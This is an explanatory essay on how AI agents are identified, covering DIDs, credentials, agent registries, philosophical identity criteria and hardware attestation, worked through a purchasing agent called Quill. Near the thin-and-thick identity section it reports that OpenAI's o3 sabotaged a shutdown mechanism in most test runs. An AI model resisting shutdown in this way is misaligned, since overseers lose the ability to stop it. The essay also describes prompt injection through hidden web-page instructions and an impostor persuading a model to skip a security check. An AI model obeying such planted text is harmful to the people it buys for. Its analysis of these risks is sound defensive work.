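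A valid answer proves that someone used a private key matching a currently listed key after the supplier sent the challenge. As with any signature, the signer could be a thief with a copy of the key, so Sporny and colleagues expect high-stakes systems to require additional evidence.

Passing the test today shows the supplier that the program now connected can use Quill's key. Unless last week's order was itself signed, the supplier still doesn't know what placed it. Passing the test also doesn't show that Orchard allowed Quill to buy 40,000 jars.

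The subject of a DID can change while the keys stay the same. Sporny and colleagues describe a one-person business that uses a DID for its financial dealings and later becomes a limited liability company. The owner keeps using the DID because they consider it the same business, but the tax authority sees a different legal entity. A supplier may not care as long as someone pays the bills, but a lender who relied on the owner's personal liability probably would.

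### Changing keys and retiring a DID

Orchard can rotate Quill's key, meaning replace it, without changing Quill's DID. It generates a new pair of keys, adds the public one to the document as `key-2` and gives the private one to Quill's software. Once suppliers' saved copies of the document have had time to expire, Orchard removes `key-1`. It can instead leave the old key in the document with a `revoked` date, after which other parties' software should reject any proof that relies on that key. Suppliers don't have to update their records, because those contain only the DID.

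Rotation makes old signatures harder to check. Suppose Quill signed an order in June and Orchard removed the key in August. A supplier who resolves the DID in October won't find the key that verifies the order. The supplier needs the document as it stood in June. Some methods keep old versions, but the `web` method publishes only the current file. The supplier could save a copy of the document with each order, but that would be weak evidence in a dispute because the supplier could have edited it.

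When Orchard retires Quill, it should deactivate the DID so that nobody accepts the old keys. Under some methods, the controller records the deactivation, and a resolver can report it with code 410. Under `web`, Orchard deletes the file. A supplier's software then gets "not found", which could also mean a mistyped DID or a badly configured server.

### Four methods compared

The table compares four methods. One of them, did:ethr, uses the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so no single operator can rewrite it.

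| Method | Who can change the document | Whether keys can rotate | Whom a supplier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | Nobody | No, because a new key makes a new DID | Whoever holds the private key |
| did:web | Whoever can publish at the web address | Yes, by editing the file | The domain's registrar, the DNS operators, the certificate authority and the web host |
| did:plc | Whoever holds one of the DID's rotation keys | Yes, by a signed update | The directory's operator, and any hosting service that holds a rotation key |
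| did:ethr | Whoever controls the Ethereum account recorded as the owner | Yes, by a transaction with a fee | The computers that maintain the blockchain, the authors of the registry's code and whoever runs the server that reads the ledger |

A did:key identifier is an encoded public key. Software works out the whole DID document from the identifier, so there is no file to download or tamper with, and resolution works without an Internet connection. Such identifiers are called self-certifying, because anyone can check that the key belongs to the identifier without asking a registry. The drawback is that if a thief copies the private key, Orchard can't revoke it and has to tell every supplier to stop accepting the DID.

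The social network Bluesky developed did:plc for its users' accounts. The identifier is a hash of the first signed entry in a log, and a rotation key must sign each later entry. Anyone can check the signatures from the first entry to the latest, so the directory's operator can't invent a new key for Quill. However, it could reject an update from Orchard or fail to show one to suppliers. Under did:ethr, the shared ledger replaces the directory, and Orchard pays a fee for each change. Methods also differ in how a controller regains access after losing a key. Some use separate recovery keys.

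Quill's DID uses the method that depends most on outside companies. If Orchard forgets to renew orchard.example, a stranger can register it and get a valid certificate, because the certificate authority checks only who controls the domain. The stranger can then put a new file at `/quill/did.json` with the same `id` but their own public key. A supplier who resolves `did:web:orchard.example:quill` receives the stranger's document, sends a challenge and gets an answer that passes every part of the test. The stranger doesn't need Orchard's private key to do this, and Orchard can't use that key to get the DID back.

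Dependence on a domain also has an advantage, because a buyer can read "orchard.example" in the DID and may recognise it from an invoice. Self-certifying identifiers are long strings of random-looking characters, and Sporny and colleagues concede that making identifiers unique without a central registry makes them harder to remember. A supplier who knows only the name "Quill" still needs a directory or an introduction to find the right did:key, and the DID standard leaves that problem to other specifications.

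### Verifiable credentials

DID systems use verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about a subject, for claims that a DID document doesn't show, such as whether Quill may spend Orchard's money. Ramil and colleagues describe a "trust triangle" in which an issuer makes and signs the claim, a holder stores it, and a verifier checks it.

Suppose Orchard wants to cap Quill's orders at €5,000. As the issuer, Orchard first sends a challenge to Quill's software to check that it controls Quill's DID. Orchard then signs a credential stating that the subject of that DID may buy packaging for Orchard, up to €5,000 per order, until 31 December. When the supplier asks for proof of authority, Quill's software, as the holder, sends the credential with a signature over a new challenge.

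As the verifier, the supplier checks that Orchard's signature is valid, that the credential has not expired, that Orchard has not revoked it, and that the DID in the credential is the one used to answer the challenge. If 40,000 jars cost €0.25 each, the order comes to €10,000, and the supplier's software can reject it without a phone call.

The supplier still has to decide which issuers to believe. Orchard is a good source on Quill's spending limit but a poor one on its own solvency, for which a bank's credential would be better. A thief with a copy of the credential would still need Quill's private key to use it. If the thief had that key too, they could spend the €5,000 allowance.

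### Agent systems that use DIDs

In *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) proposed building each agent's identity from a DID and a set of credentials covering its capabilities, origin, expected behaviour and security. The framework also includes the Agent Name Service for finding agents and a shared layer for ending an agent's sessions on every service at once.

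Much of Huang and colleagues' argument concerns delegation. In one example, a user, Alice, asks a planning agent for financial advice, and it starts one agent to analyse markets and another to handle tax. They argue that if the tax agent opens a client's files without permission, ordinary OAuth records may not show whether Alice or the planner is responsible. They would give each agent its own DID, with a credential linking it to the agent that started it, so that an investigator could follow the links back to Alice.

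The framework also has rules for when an agent gets a new identifier. A long-lived agent keeps its identifier through restarts as long as its core attributes and memory persist. Each run of a short-lived agent gets a new one, and so does each copy of an agent, with a record of where the copy came from. Under these rules, thirty copies of Quill would have thirty identifiers, and the supplier could tell which copy ordered the jars. The paper lists an analysis, a definition and a design as its main contributions, but no experiment, so it is better evidence of what such a system would need than of how well it would work.

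*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon et al., 2025) describes a prototype in which each agent had a DID recorded on a ledger and held credentials from third parties. When two agents started a conversation, they first proved control of their DIDs and exchanged credentials. The prototype showed that the approach is technically feasible, but it had limitations when an agent's language model alone controlled the security procedures.

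Under such an arrangement, an impostor might persuade the model not to send a challenge, and would then not have to forge a signature. Quill's developers could reduce this risk by moving the test into ordinary code that runs before a message reaches the language model. The code would reject any request to change the delivery address that lacked a valid signature, however easily the model could be persuaded.

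### ERC-8004 and agents for sale

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on Ethereum. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that it defines separate registries for agents' identities, their reputations and independent checks of their work. Each agent's registration is a uniquely numbered token of the kind used to trade digital art. The token points to a file that lists the agent's name and endpoints. The token's owner can sell it or change where it points.

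Suppose Orchard registers Quill as token 731 and Quill collects two hundred good reviews from suppliers. Orchard then sells the token to another firm. Under the early 2026 version of the proposal, the transfer clears the wallet address where the agent receives payments, and the new owner must prove control of a new wallet before linking it. This keeps customers from paying the previous owner by mistake. The endpoints stay the same until the new owner updates the file.

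The reviews stay attached to number 731, so the new owner can connect that number to different software and keep Quill's reputation, as Orchard could with marketplace account 48213. Unlike the marketplace, the blockchain keeps a public record of the transfer, so a supplier can look up the date of the sale and ignore earlier reviews. A DID can also change hands, but its owner may do this by giving someone the private key, which leaves no record for a supplier to check.

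Standards of this kind are still at an early stage. Xia and colleagues counted 13 Ethereum proposals that deal directly with AI or agents, only two of which had reached "Final", the status for a stable specification. They add that developers often put drafts into production, so a proposal's status is a poor guide to how many people use it. In *TessIndex*, Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) call ERC-8004 "lightweight" because it lacks much of what they think commerce between agents requires, and they propose a fuller registry.

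### Who should issue agents' identifiers

Some researchers think that central registries can't handle agents, and that agents therefore need DIDs. Ramil and colleagues make the strongest version of this claim, arguing that central issuance requires a registrar everyone trusts and a single lasting endpoint. Agents can multiply and disappear at machine speed, on platforms that don't trust one another and share no registrar. They conclude that only self-certifying DIDs meet their requirement that each agent have a unique identifier.

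Uniqueness is a weak basis for that conclusion. A program can create a unique identifier by choosing a long random number. In a common format with 122 random bits, the chance that any two of *n* numbers match is roughly *n*² / 2^123, or about one in ten trillion for a trillion agents. Central issuers can also guarantee uniqueness, because the name of the marketplace and the number 48213 together identify only one account. A self-certifying DID adds a way to prove control of the identifier without asking the issuer.

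The claim about speed has a similar problem, because SPIFFE, described earlier, already gives short-lived processes certificates from an authority the organisation runs. Ramil and colleagues object that SPIFFE identifies the process and not the model inside it, but they accept that it could work underneath their framework's cryptographic layer. They compare DIDs with email addresses, which need a lasting mailbox, unlike certificates or account numbers.

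Copying and retirement are difficult to handle with self-certifying identifiers too. If an engineer copies all of Quill's files, the copy includes the private key, so the original and the copy can both answer challenges for the same DID. The copy gets its own identifier only if something generates a new key for it, and a thief has no reason to do that. Retirement is difficult because nobody can deactivate a did:key. If Quill's private key survives in a forgotten backup, anyone who finds it can still produce valid signatures years after Orchard has shut Quill down.

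Other methods allow deactivation, but they need somewhere to record it. Ramil and colleagues expect a registry, usually a blockchain, to store DIDs and lists of revoked credentials. No single company runs the registry, but everyone must rely on it, and writing to it costs money. According to Xia and colleagues, creating one common type of programmable Ethereum account takes about 18 times as much paid computation as a simple transfer. Registering a DID may cost less than that, but any fee matters for an agent that exists for a few seconds.

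The case for DIDs is stronger when an agent works across several companies' systems. Saucier points out that an agent on two platforms becomes a separate local account on each, often with nothing in the logs to connect them. If someone steals the agent's key, the agent has no straightforward way to get a replacement that other systems will recognise. Saucier criticises the "agent accounts" that platforms now offer because each one still belongs to the platform that issued it. A DID would let Quill keep one identifier everywhere, and a supplier could check it without opening an account.

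A central issuer, however, can do things that a self-certifying DID can't. The marketplace can ask for a company registration number and a deposit before it opens an account, limit each company to a few accounts, and suspend one that causes trouble. Self-certifying DIDs, by contrast, are so easy to create that a supplier who blocks one may face another a moment later. The marketplace can also restore access if Orchard loses its password. But Orchard could lose Quill's account and its order history if the marketplace makes a mistake or changes its policy.

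Some designs combine the two approaches. In Goenka and colleagues' design, a blockchain holds ownership records and a hash of each agent's data, while central servers hold the data itself. Anyone can detect a change to the data by comparing it with the hash, but the servers' operator can still take the data offline.

Orchard could do something simpler with existing tools. Each copy of Quill would generate its own did:key when it starts, and Orchard would use its permanent DID to issue that copy a credential that expires after an hour. A supplier would need to recognise only Orchard's DID. After a copy shuts down, its key could still produce valid signatures, but its credential would expire within an hour. Orchard would be the central issuer for its own agents, so a thief who took over its permanent DID could authorise as many new copies of Quill as they wanted.

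## Why an identifier does not settle which agent it is

Suppose the supplier traces the order for 40,000 jars to account 48213 and to a key in Quill's DID document, and bills Orchard, saying that Quill ordered them. Orchard's manager replies that an engineer replaced Quill's language model the day before the order, that a second copy of the software was running under the same key, and that the agent now answering as Quill has no record of the order. Whether Quill placed the order depends on what counts as Quill, and the account number and the key don't determine that.

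### Identity criteria and anchors

Philosophers call a rule for answering such questions an identity criterion. It is a relation *R* such that, for any agents *x* and *y*,

*x* = *y* if and only if *R*(*x*, *y*)

The equals sign means that *x* and *y* are one thing. Two jars from the same mould may be alike in every way a buyer cares about, but they are still two jars. With Quill, *x* might be the agent that placed last week's order and *y* the agent answering messages today. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, similarly describe a criterion for persons as an account of when someone at one time and someone at a later time are the same person. On John Locke's criterion, as they present it, the later person is the earlier one if they remember the earlier one's thoughts and experiences.

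Because *R* has to match identity, every agent must bear *R* to itself. If *x* bears *R* to *y*, then *y* must bear *R* to *x*, and if *y* also bears *R* to *z*, then *x* must bear *R* to *z*. The criterion must also be non-circular, meaning that someone could work out whether *R* holds without already knowing whether *x* and *y* are the same agent. "Both are Quill" fails this test. So does "both rightfully use account 48213", if the only way to say who rightfully uses the account is to say that Quill does.

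The requirements for an anchor are weaker. An anchor is an identifier that people use as a fixed point for records, messages and claims about an agent, without defining what that agent is. The notation ref(*i*, *t*) denotes whatever identifier *i* leads to at time *t*. 48213 works as an anchor if the marketplace keeps one entry under that number and lets people find it, even if ref(48213, June) and ref(48213, October) differ. Similarly, a hospital can file notes under "bed 12" for years while patients come and go, as long as somebody also records who was in the bed.

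### The argument against "same identifier"

The simplest proposal is that *x* and *y* are the same agent if and only if they have the same identifier. Some engineers work this way. Rodriguez's naming scheme, described earlier, counts two identifiers as denoting one agent only when they match byte for byte. The case against the proposal has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If having the same identifier were the criterion, one identifier could never cover two agents, and one agent could never change its identifier.
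2. One identifier sometimes covers two agents, or one agent sometimes changes its identifier.
3. Therefore, having the same identifier is not the criterion.

Premise 1 follows from the words "if and only if". The "if" rules out two agents under one identifier, and the "only if" rules out an agent that switches identifiers. Premise 2 needs just one real case of either kind, so a defender of the proposal has to rebut every example.

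The proposal has a problem because an agent usually has several identifiers. Suppose that two agents are the same if they share at least one identifier and different if they share none. Quill shares account 48213 with Orchard's returns agent, and the returns agent shares an API key with an agent that checks stock, but Quill and the stock agent share no identifiers. Quill would then be the same agent as the returns agent, and the returns agent the same as the stock agent, but Quill would be different from the stock agent, which is impossible.

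Someone who holds that an identifier settles which agent it is can avoid this problem by choosing one kind of identifier, such as the DID, and giving each agent exactly one. The relation then has the right logical form. But a marketplace that counts accounts and a supplier that counts DIDs will often get different totals, and anyone defending this view must give a reason for preferring one count.

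### Five changes to Quill

**The model changes.** Orchard replaces the licensed language model with another developer's and leaves the prompt, the memory and the account alone. People disagree about whether Quill survives this change. It still has its job, its records and its unfinished orders, like a clerk after retraining, but the part that did all the reasoning is gone. The case gives premise 2 little support, because a defender of "same identifier" can say that Quill survived, and many people would agree.

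**The key is on two servers.** Two copies of Quill run on different machines with the same private key and the same DID. At noon, one orders jars and the other has no record of the order. They could be two agents sharing one identifier or one agent working in two places, so this case is contested too. It is also hard to prevent, because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, nobody can enforce a limit of one running instance without tying it to particular hardware.

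**Quill moves to a new DID.** Orchard changes its domain name and publishes a new DID for Quill, while the same process, with the same memory, keeps negotiating for lids. Few people would say that a different agent had taken over mid-negotiation. If Quill had a did:key identifier, which changes with the key, the "same identifier" test would imply that replacing the key as a routine precaution destroyed the agent.

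If Orchard sells account 48213, whether the account still belongs to the same agent depends on what the buyer gets. If Orchard sells its whole purchasing business, including the software and memory, it is natural to say that Quill has a new principal. But if the buyer takes only the account and connects it to its own agent, Thrift, the page for 48213 now shows years of orders that Thrift never made. The same identifier has then referred to two agents, one after the other, unless one thinks that the account itself is the agent.

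If a thief takes over Quill's account and types orders by hand, a human is using Quill's identifier, but nobody would say the human has become Quill. If the thief connects another program instead, a second agent is using the identifier. The case is harder if the thief leaves Quill's software running but rewrites its instructions, so that the same process, with the same memory, now buys for the thief. Some would say this is still Quill, following bad instructions, and others would call it a new agent.

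The cases of the new DID, the account sold without its software, and the thief's own program are therefore enough to support premise 2 without resolving the disputes about replaced models and running copies.

### How a number can pick out an agent without defining it

People can use the number 48213 to talk about Quill even if it doesn't define Quill. The philosopher Saul Kripke described how this works for ordinary names. A description can give a name's meaning, so that the two are synonyms, or it can merely fix the name's reference by showing people which thing the name stands for.

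The University of Washington course handout *Kripke* illustrates this distinction, from Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, with the name "Aristotle". Suppose "Aristotle" meant "Plato's most famous student". Then "Plato taught Aristotle" would mean "Plato taught Plato's most famous student", which could not have been false. But "Plato taught Aristotle" could have been false, because Aristotle might never have met Plato. So the description is not what the name means, though it can tell a newcomer which man the name stands for.

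Kripke also used the example of a stick, S, whose length fixes the reference of "metre". If someone had heated the stick, it would have been longer than a metre. Salmon (2020), in *Naming and Non-necessity*, examines a dispute about whether a person can know without measuring that stick S is one metre long. The difference between fixing a reference and giving a meaning doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved.

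When Orchard's manager first tells the supplier that "Quill is the agent on account 48213", the number establishes which agent the name refers to, but it isn't what the name means. If "Quill" meant "whichever agent is on account 48213", the sentence "Last night a thief was on account 48213, and Quill wasn't" would contradict itself. The supplier might doubt that sentence but would understand it, and after a theft it is what Orchard most needs to be able to say.

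### Names that drift

Names can also move to new bearers without anyone intending it. On Kripke's picture, a speaker today refers to Aristotle through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who knew him. Gareth Evans produced a counterexample, which *Proper name change* (1998) retells. "Madagascar" was originally the name of a part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo applied it to the island, thinking he was following local usage. The chain from today's speakers runs back through Marco Polo to the mainland, so Kripke's picture implies that "Madagascar" still names part of the mainland, when in fact it names the island. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) traces the history and suggests that the decisive shift came in the 16th century, not the 17th.

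According to another University of Washington handout, Evans agreed with Kripke that an account of naming needs a causal component, but thought the theory needed amending. He proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. Michaelson (2022) defends a version of the causal theory that is meant to accommodate switches in a name's reference. One could also deny that any name switched, and treat the island's name as a new name with an old spelling.

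The reference of "Quill" could shift in the same way. Suppose Orchard passes its purchasing to a new agent one product at a time and keeps the display name. At first, nearly everything suppliers believe about "Quill" comes from dealing with the old agent. A year later, most of it comes from dealing with the new one, so on Evans's view the name now refers to the new agent, even though nobody announced a change. It is less convincing to say that the account number has become a new name, because the marketplace has kept a single database entry for 48213 throughout.

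On Evans's theory, if a thief traded under Quill's name for long enough, the thief would become the main source of what suppliers believe about "Quill", and the name might then refer to the thief's program. Even if people's use of the name changed what it referred to, the thief would still have no right to the account, because nobody with the authority to grant that right had done so.

### Models, machines and conversations

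Philosophers of mind have proposed several other criteria, mostly for chatbots. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people are talking to "quasi-agents", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that each one is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the five tests by which Chalmers compares the candidates. The right one should:

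- actually process the inputs and produce the outputs;
- last through the conversation;
- have consistent apparent beliefs and desires;
- really have the beliefs and desires that it appears to have;
- be a single system.

Identifying the agent with its model works badly. Chalmers objects that the model is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different settings. A simpler problem for the supplier is that other firms license Quill's model, so if having the same weights were the criterion, a competitor's purchasing agent would be Quill.

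The hardware doesn't settle which agent it is either. A service may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine handles other customers' conversations at the same time. Chalmers therefore considers the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. Some services switch models partway through a conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons for longer. To cover that case, he prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

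Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that nothing lasts through the conversation. As Keeling and Street report his view, each step is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and only the written record connects it to the next. They reply that the chatbot's character arises from the exchange between user and model, and that Birch is wrong to look for it inside the machine. In their view, the character is real if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts the conversation more efficiently than describing the hardware would. They claim only that this is plausible.

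Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch by appealing to how language models work. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it stores intermediate results that it uses to predict later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles a plan. When Anthropic's model Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of a line that ended in "rabbit".

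This is good evidence that more than a transcript connects the steps while one machine is working. The evidence is weaker when the conversation moves to another machine, because services usually rebuild the stored results there from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the same model rebuilds essentially the same results, including its plans. A different model produces its own results and might finish the rhyme differently. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two minds when the model changes, whereas Chalmers counts one thread.

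Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics and neglecting phenomenology, or how things are experienced. This omission matters to someone who wants to know whether anyone is there to talk to, but much less to a supplier trying to collect an unpaid bill.

A larger difficulty is that Quill has more than one conversation. If it deals with fifty suppliers in fifty threads, the thread view seems to imply that there are fifty agents, and the one that promised a supplier prompt payment might not be the one that places the order. Orchard could answer that Quill's shared memory joins the threads. Leibo and colleagues also focus on long-running agents that keep their state and remember past dealings, because others can have a continuing relationship with them.

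Memory fails as a criterion of identity when someone copies an agent. Suppose two copies of Quill both have all the memories it had before the copying. If sharing those memories makes each copy the same agent as the original Quill, the copies must also be the same agent as each other. But only one of them remembers ordering the jars, so they don't meet the memory criterion. Philosophers can repair the criterion by adding that the memories must not have branched. Whether the program on the first server is still Quill would then depend on whether an engineer had started a copy in another building.

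### Personas

A language model can also change character within a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe research by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. Four directions of variation accounted for 70% of the differences between roles in one model, while in another it took 19. The main direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which are close to the usual helpful assistant, to roles like ghost and demon. Models can drift along this direction during a long conversation and begin to claim that they are conscious.

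Beckmann and Butlin then tested what sustains such a persona. They took a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had drifted in this way and edited only the stored results from the model's own earlier turns, moving them about 15% along that main direction. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited one always called itself a "language model". On twelve other questions, the edit lowered the model's average score from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the conscious-sounding persona).

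They derive two possible criteria for a mind from this work. Under the first, a mind is a stretch of conversation in which a single persona is active, so a conversation where the persona changes contains two minds, one after the other. Under the second, a mind is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, so the same mind appears in every conversation where that persona is active.

The experiment, which Beckmann and Butlin call preliminary, shows that one model's persona depends partly on stored traces of its earlier behaviour. It can't show whether a new persona is a new individual. They compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his skull. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but people generally regard him as one man who changed. Similarly, if a supplier's flattery pushes Quill out of character and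 it agrees to a terrible price, Orchard will persuade few people that a different agent agreed.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues, who are lawyers and a philosopher, want to know whom to penalise. Thin identity ties an act to a human principal and is compatible with almost any answer to what Quill is. Thick identity is more demanding because it requires a lasting identifier that accurately reflects one coherent set of goals. Roughly, they treat states as belonging to one agent if those states work together, as beliefs and desires do, to produce action towards the same ends. They require only behaviour that looks like the pursuit of goals, not consciousness or a continuous physical body.

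A second version of the story about the twins Anna and Betty shows why the goals matter. This time, each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's offences, or transfer her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. To deter either twin, the law has to penalise both and treat them as a single agent. By the same reasoning, two copies of Quill that care only about Orchard's supply of jars would count as one agent, even with separate accounts, but they would count as two if each wanted the best sales record for itself.

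Somebody then has to find out what goals the copies have. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, a safety organisation, tested whether models would resist being switched off. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt added that the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models are concerned about their copies as well as themselves. But the added sentence also makes the shutdown sound more serious, so the models may have reacted to that.

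Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is hard to apply. Agents start swarms of helpers that may last for minutes, models from different companies work on one task, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. All of an agent's parts can also be replaced gradually, and Arbel and colleagues concede that psychological continuity alone doesn't determine how much an agent can change and still be the same agent.

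The table applies four criteria to the five changes and asks whether there is still one agent, Quill.

| Change | Same identifier | Same weights | Same thread or memory | Same goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, same account | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the new model pursues the old goals |
| Files and key on two servers | Yes | Yes | Unclear, because the memories branch | Yes, if the copies share their goals |
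| New DID | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account sold, buyer connects Thrift | Yes | Only if Thrift uses the same model | No | Usually no |
| Account stolen, thief connects a program | Yes | Only if the program uses the same model | No | No |

In the last three rows, the "same identifier" criterion gives the least believable answer. The argument against it holds even though none of the other criteria works well in every case.

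Otsuka and colleagues define AI identity differently, as a continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what others observe it doing. This definition helps people notice problems, such as Quill ordering phones when Orchard has declared it a buyer of packaging. But it can't be used to count agents, because two copies of Quill could both fit the declaration.

### Is a working address enough?

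A pragmatist might say that the supplier is wasting its time asking which agent it is dealing with. Leibo and colleagues, following the philosopher William James, would drop any distinction that makes no practical difference. The supplier wants €10,000, and if the marketplace holds a deposit for account 48213, it can pay the supplier without deciding whether the agent is a set of weights, a thread or a persona.

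Legal practice also supports the pragmatist. A court can arrest a ship without asking how many of its planks are original. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017 without claiming that the river is conscious. If lawmakers had to wait for philosophers to agree on what an agent is, suppliers might wait forever. The variety of rival criteria strengthens this objection, because whichever one a law used, supporters of the others could attack it.

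The pragmatist is right about the deposit if Orchard should bear the loss. If a thief placed the order, paying the supplier from Orchard's deposit moves the loss from one victim to another. That may be a sensible rule, but somebody has to choose it, because the address doesn't determine who should bear the loss.

Other practical questions concern what is behind the address, so differences there count by James's test. A supplier who reads two hundred good reviews of 48213 wants to know whether the agent that earned them is the one now asking for credit. An engineer investigating the jar order needs to know whether the fault is in the model, which other firms use too, or in one copy's memory.

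A pragmatist can accept all this and use a different criterion for each purpose. Having the same weights would matter for a safety recall, having the same memory for a promise about delivery dates, and having the same legal owner for a debt. Beckmann and Butlin mention an argument by Jones and colleagues that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts. The pragmatist view also fits well with the approach of Leibo and colleagues, who ask which obligations are useful for which systems in which settings. It gives up only the claim that a working address is enough to settle which agent it is.

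### Does registration create the agent?

A conventionalist would dispute premise 2. The company Orchard began to exist when someone registered it, because the law says that registration creates a company, and nobody has to find a part of the company that is really Orchard. As Arbel and colleagues note, a company persists even if every part of it is replaced, and it can be liable for wrongdoing even when nobody knows which employee was responsible.

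A legislature could create registered agents in the same way. Agent 731 would exist from the day of its registration until its removal, and whatever software its owner connected would be part of it. After a sale, Thrift would be 731's new software. Two running copies would be parts of one agent, like two branches of a shop. A new registration would create a new agent, whatever memories it had, as a sole trader who forms a company creates a new legal entity. The contrary judgements about the five cases would then be habits formed from dealing with people and animals, which can't be copied or sold in parts. Leibo and colleagues' view of personhood, described earlier, is similar.

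This objection is harder to answer than the pragmatist's because it supplies a real criterion, that *x* and *y* have the same lawful registration. This criterion has the right logical form, and a lawyer can apply it without first deciding whether *x* and *y* are the same agent.

One reply is that even with company registers, holding the credential does not give someone the status. Suppose a stranger obtains Orchard's filing password and submits a form that names the stranger as its only director. The public record now lists the stranger, who is still not a director, because directors are appointed by a decision made under the company's rules and the form only records that decision. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires the registrar to remove material from the register if a court has found it to be forged and ordered its removal.

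The reply refutes the claim that whoever can log in as Quill is Quill, or is entitled to act as Quill, but a conventionalist can still say that the rules for correcting mistakes are part of the convention. British law even supports the claim that registration creates companies, because the same Act makes a certificate of incorporation conclusive evidence that a company is duly registered. Orchard still exists, with its real directors, after the stranger files the false form.

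Registers also differ in which transfers can be reversed. Under the land-registration systems of Australia and New Zealand, an innocent buyer who registers a forged transfer usually becomes the owner, and the previous owner has to seek compensation. The forger, however, can't keep the land. Blockchain registries can be stricter. If a thief uses a stolen key to transfer the token that represents an agent, the software processes the transfer like any other, and no registrar can reverse it. If a community decided that the ledger is always right, whoever held the credential would hold the status, and a thief could become an agent's owner by stealing a key. Reversible filings are therefore evidence of the rules most societies have chosen, but they don't prove that every register must work that way.

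Registration would also leave open which programs can act for a registered agent. A company can't type an order, so the law has rules about which employees' acts count as the company's own. A registered agent would need similar rules about programs, and Arbel and colleagues propose a digital certificate for that purpose. If Orchard registered Quill as agent 731, the supplier would know that 731 exists and who owns it, but would still have to find out whether the program that ordered the jars had authority to act for 731.

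## Checking what stands behind an identifier

Engineers can bind Quill's identifiers to a key, a process, a piece of code, a set of weights, a pattern of behaviour or an owner, and each binding needs a different check.

| Binding to | What the verifier checks | What follows if the check succeeds | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key | A signature over a new challenge | Someone has just used the private key | Who used it |
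| A running process | A short-lived certificate from Orchard's own authority | A process met the conditions that Orchard had registered | Which instructions the process is following |
| Code in protected hardware | A report signed by the processor | A known piece of code was running on genuine hardware | Whether the code is sound, and what it loaded later |
| Model weights | A hash of the weights file | The file is identical to the registered one | Whether that file produced the answer |
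| Behaviour | Statistics on answers or actions | The behaviour is normal for the claimed model or agent | Whether something else behaves the same way |
| An accountable owner | A signed delegation or an entry in a registry | A known party has accepted responsibility for the agent | Whether that party knew of this act, and can pay for it |

### Processes and protected hardware

Before Quill's process can get a SPIFFE certificate, Orchard's engineers register the conditions it must meet, such as running under a particular user account and starting from a particular container image (a packaged copy of the software). When the process requests a certificate, a helper program on the same server checks these conditions with the operating system. If the process meets them, Orchard's certificate authority issues a certificate for a name such as `spiffe://orchard.example/purchasing/quill`, often valid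 for an hour or less. Any program that trusts this authority can then check the certificate and require the process to prove that it holds the matching key.

A thief who copies the certificate and its key can use them only until the certificate expires. However, an intruder who controls the server can make a different program appear to meet the conditions. The certificate also doesn't show what the process will do next. Suppose Quill reads a web page with hidden instructions to order 40,000 jars, an attack known as prompt injection. If Quill follows them, the order still comes from the right process with a valid certificate.

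Remote attestation reduces the need to trust whoever runs the server. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected region of a processor and its memory that the machine's operator can't normally read or change. If Quill's code ran in one, the supplier could check it as follows:

1. As the code loads, the processor computes its hash, called a measurement.
2. The code generates a new pair of keys inside the protected region.
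3. The supplier sends a random number.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the new public key and the random number. It signs with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
5. The supplier checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of code that it, or an auditor it trusts, has examined.

The supplier then uses the new public key to communicate with the program. If the report didn't include that key, an impostor could forward a genuine report from someone else's machine.

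The supplier still has to trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracted the chip's signing key could sign false reports. The measurement covers only what the processor hashed. Quill's code loads its prompt and memory later, so the measurement doesn't include them unless the code hashes them too. If Quill's code runs in protected hardware at Orchard but sends its requests to a language model on another company's servers, the report doesn't cover the model.

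Model providers could use protected hardware to prove which model they run. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider this promising but point out that it works only if providers adopt it.

### Why a weight hash is hard to check

A hash identifies a weights file precisely. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who downloads an open model can compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

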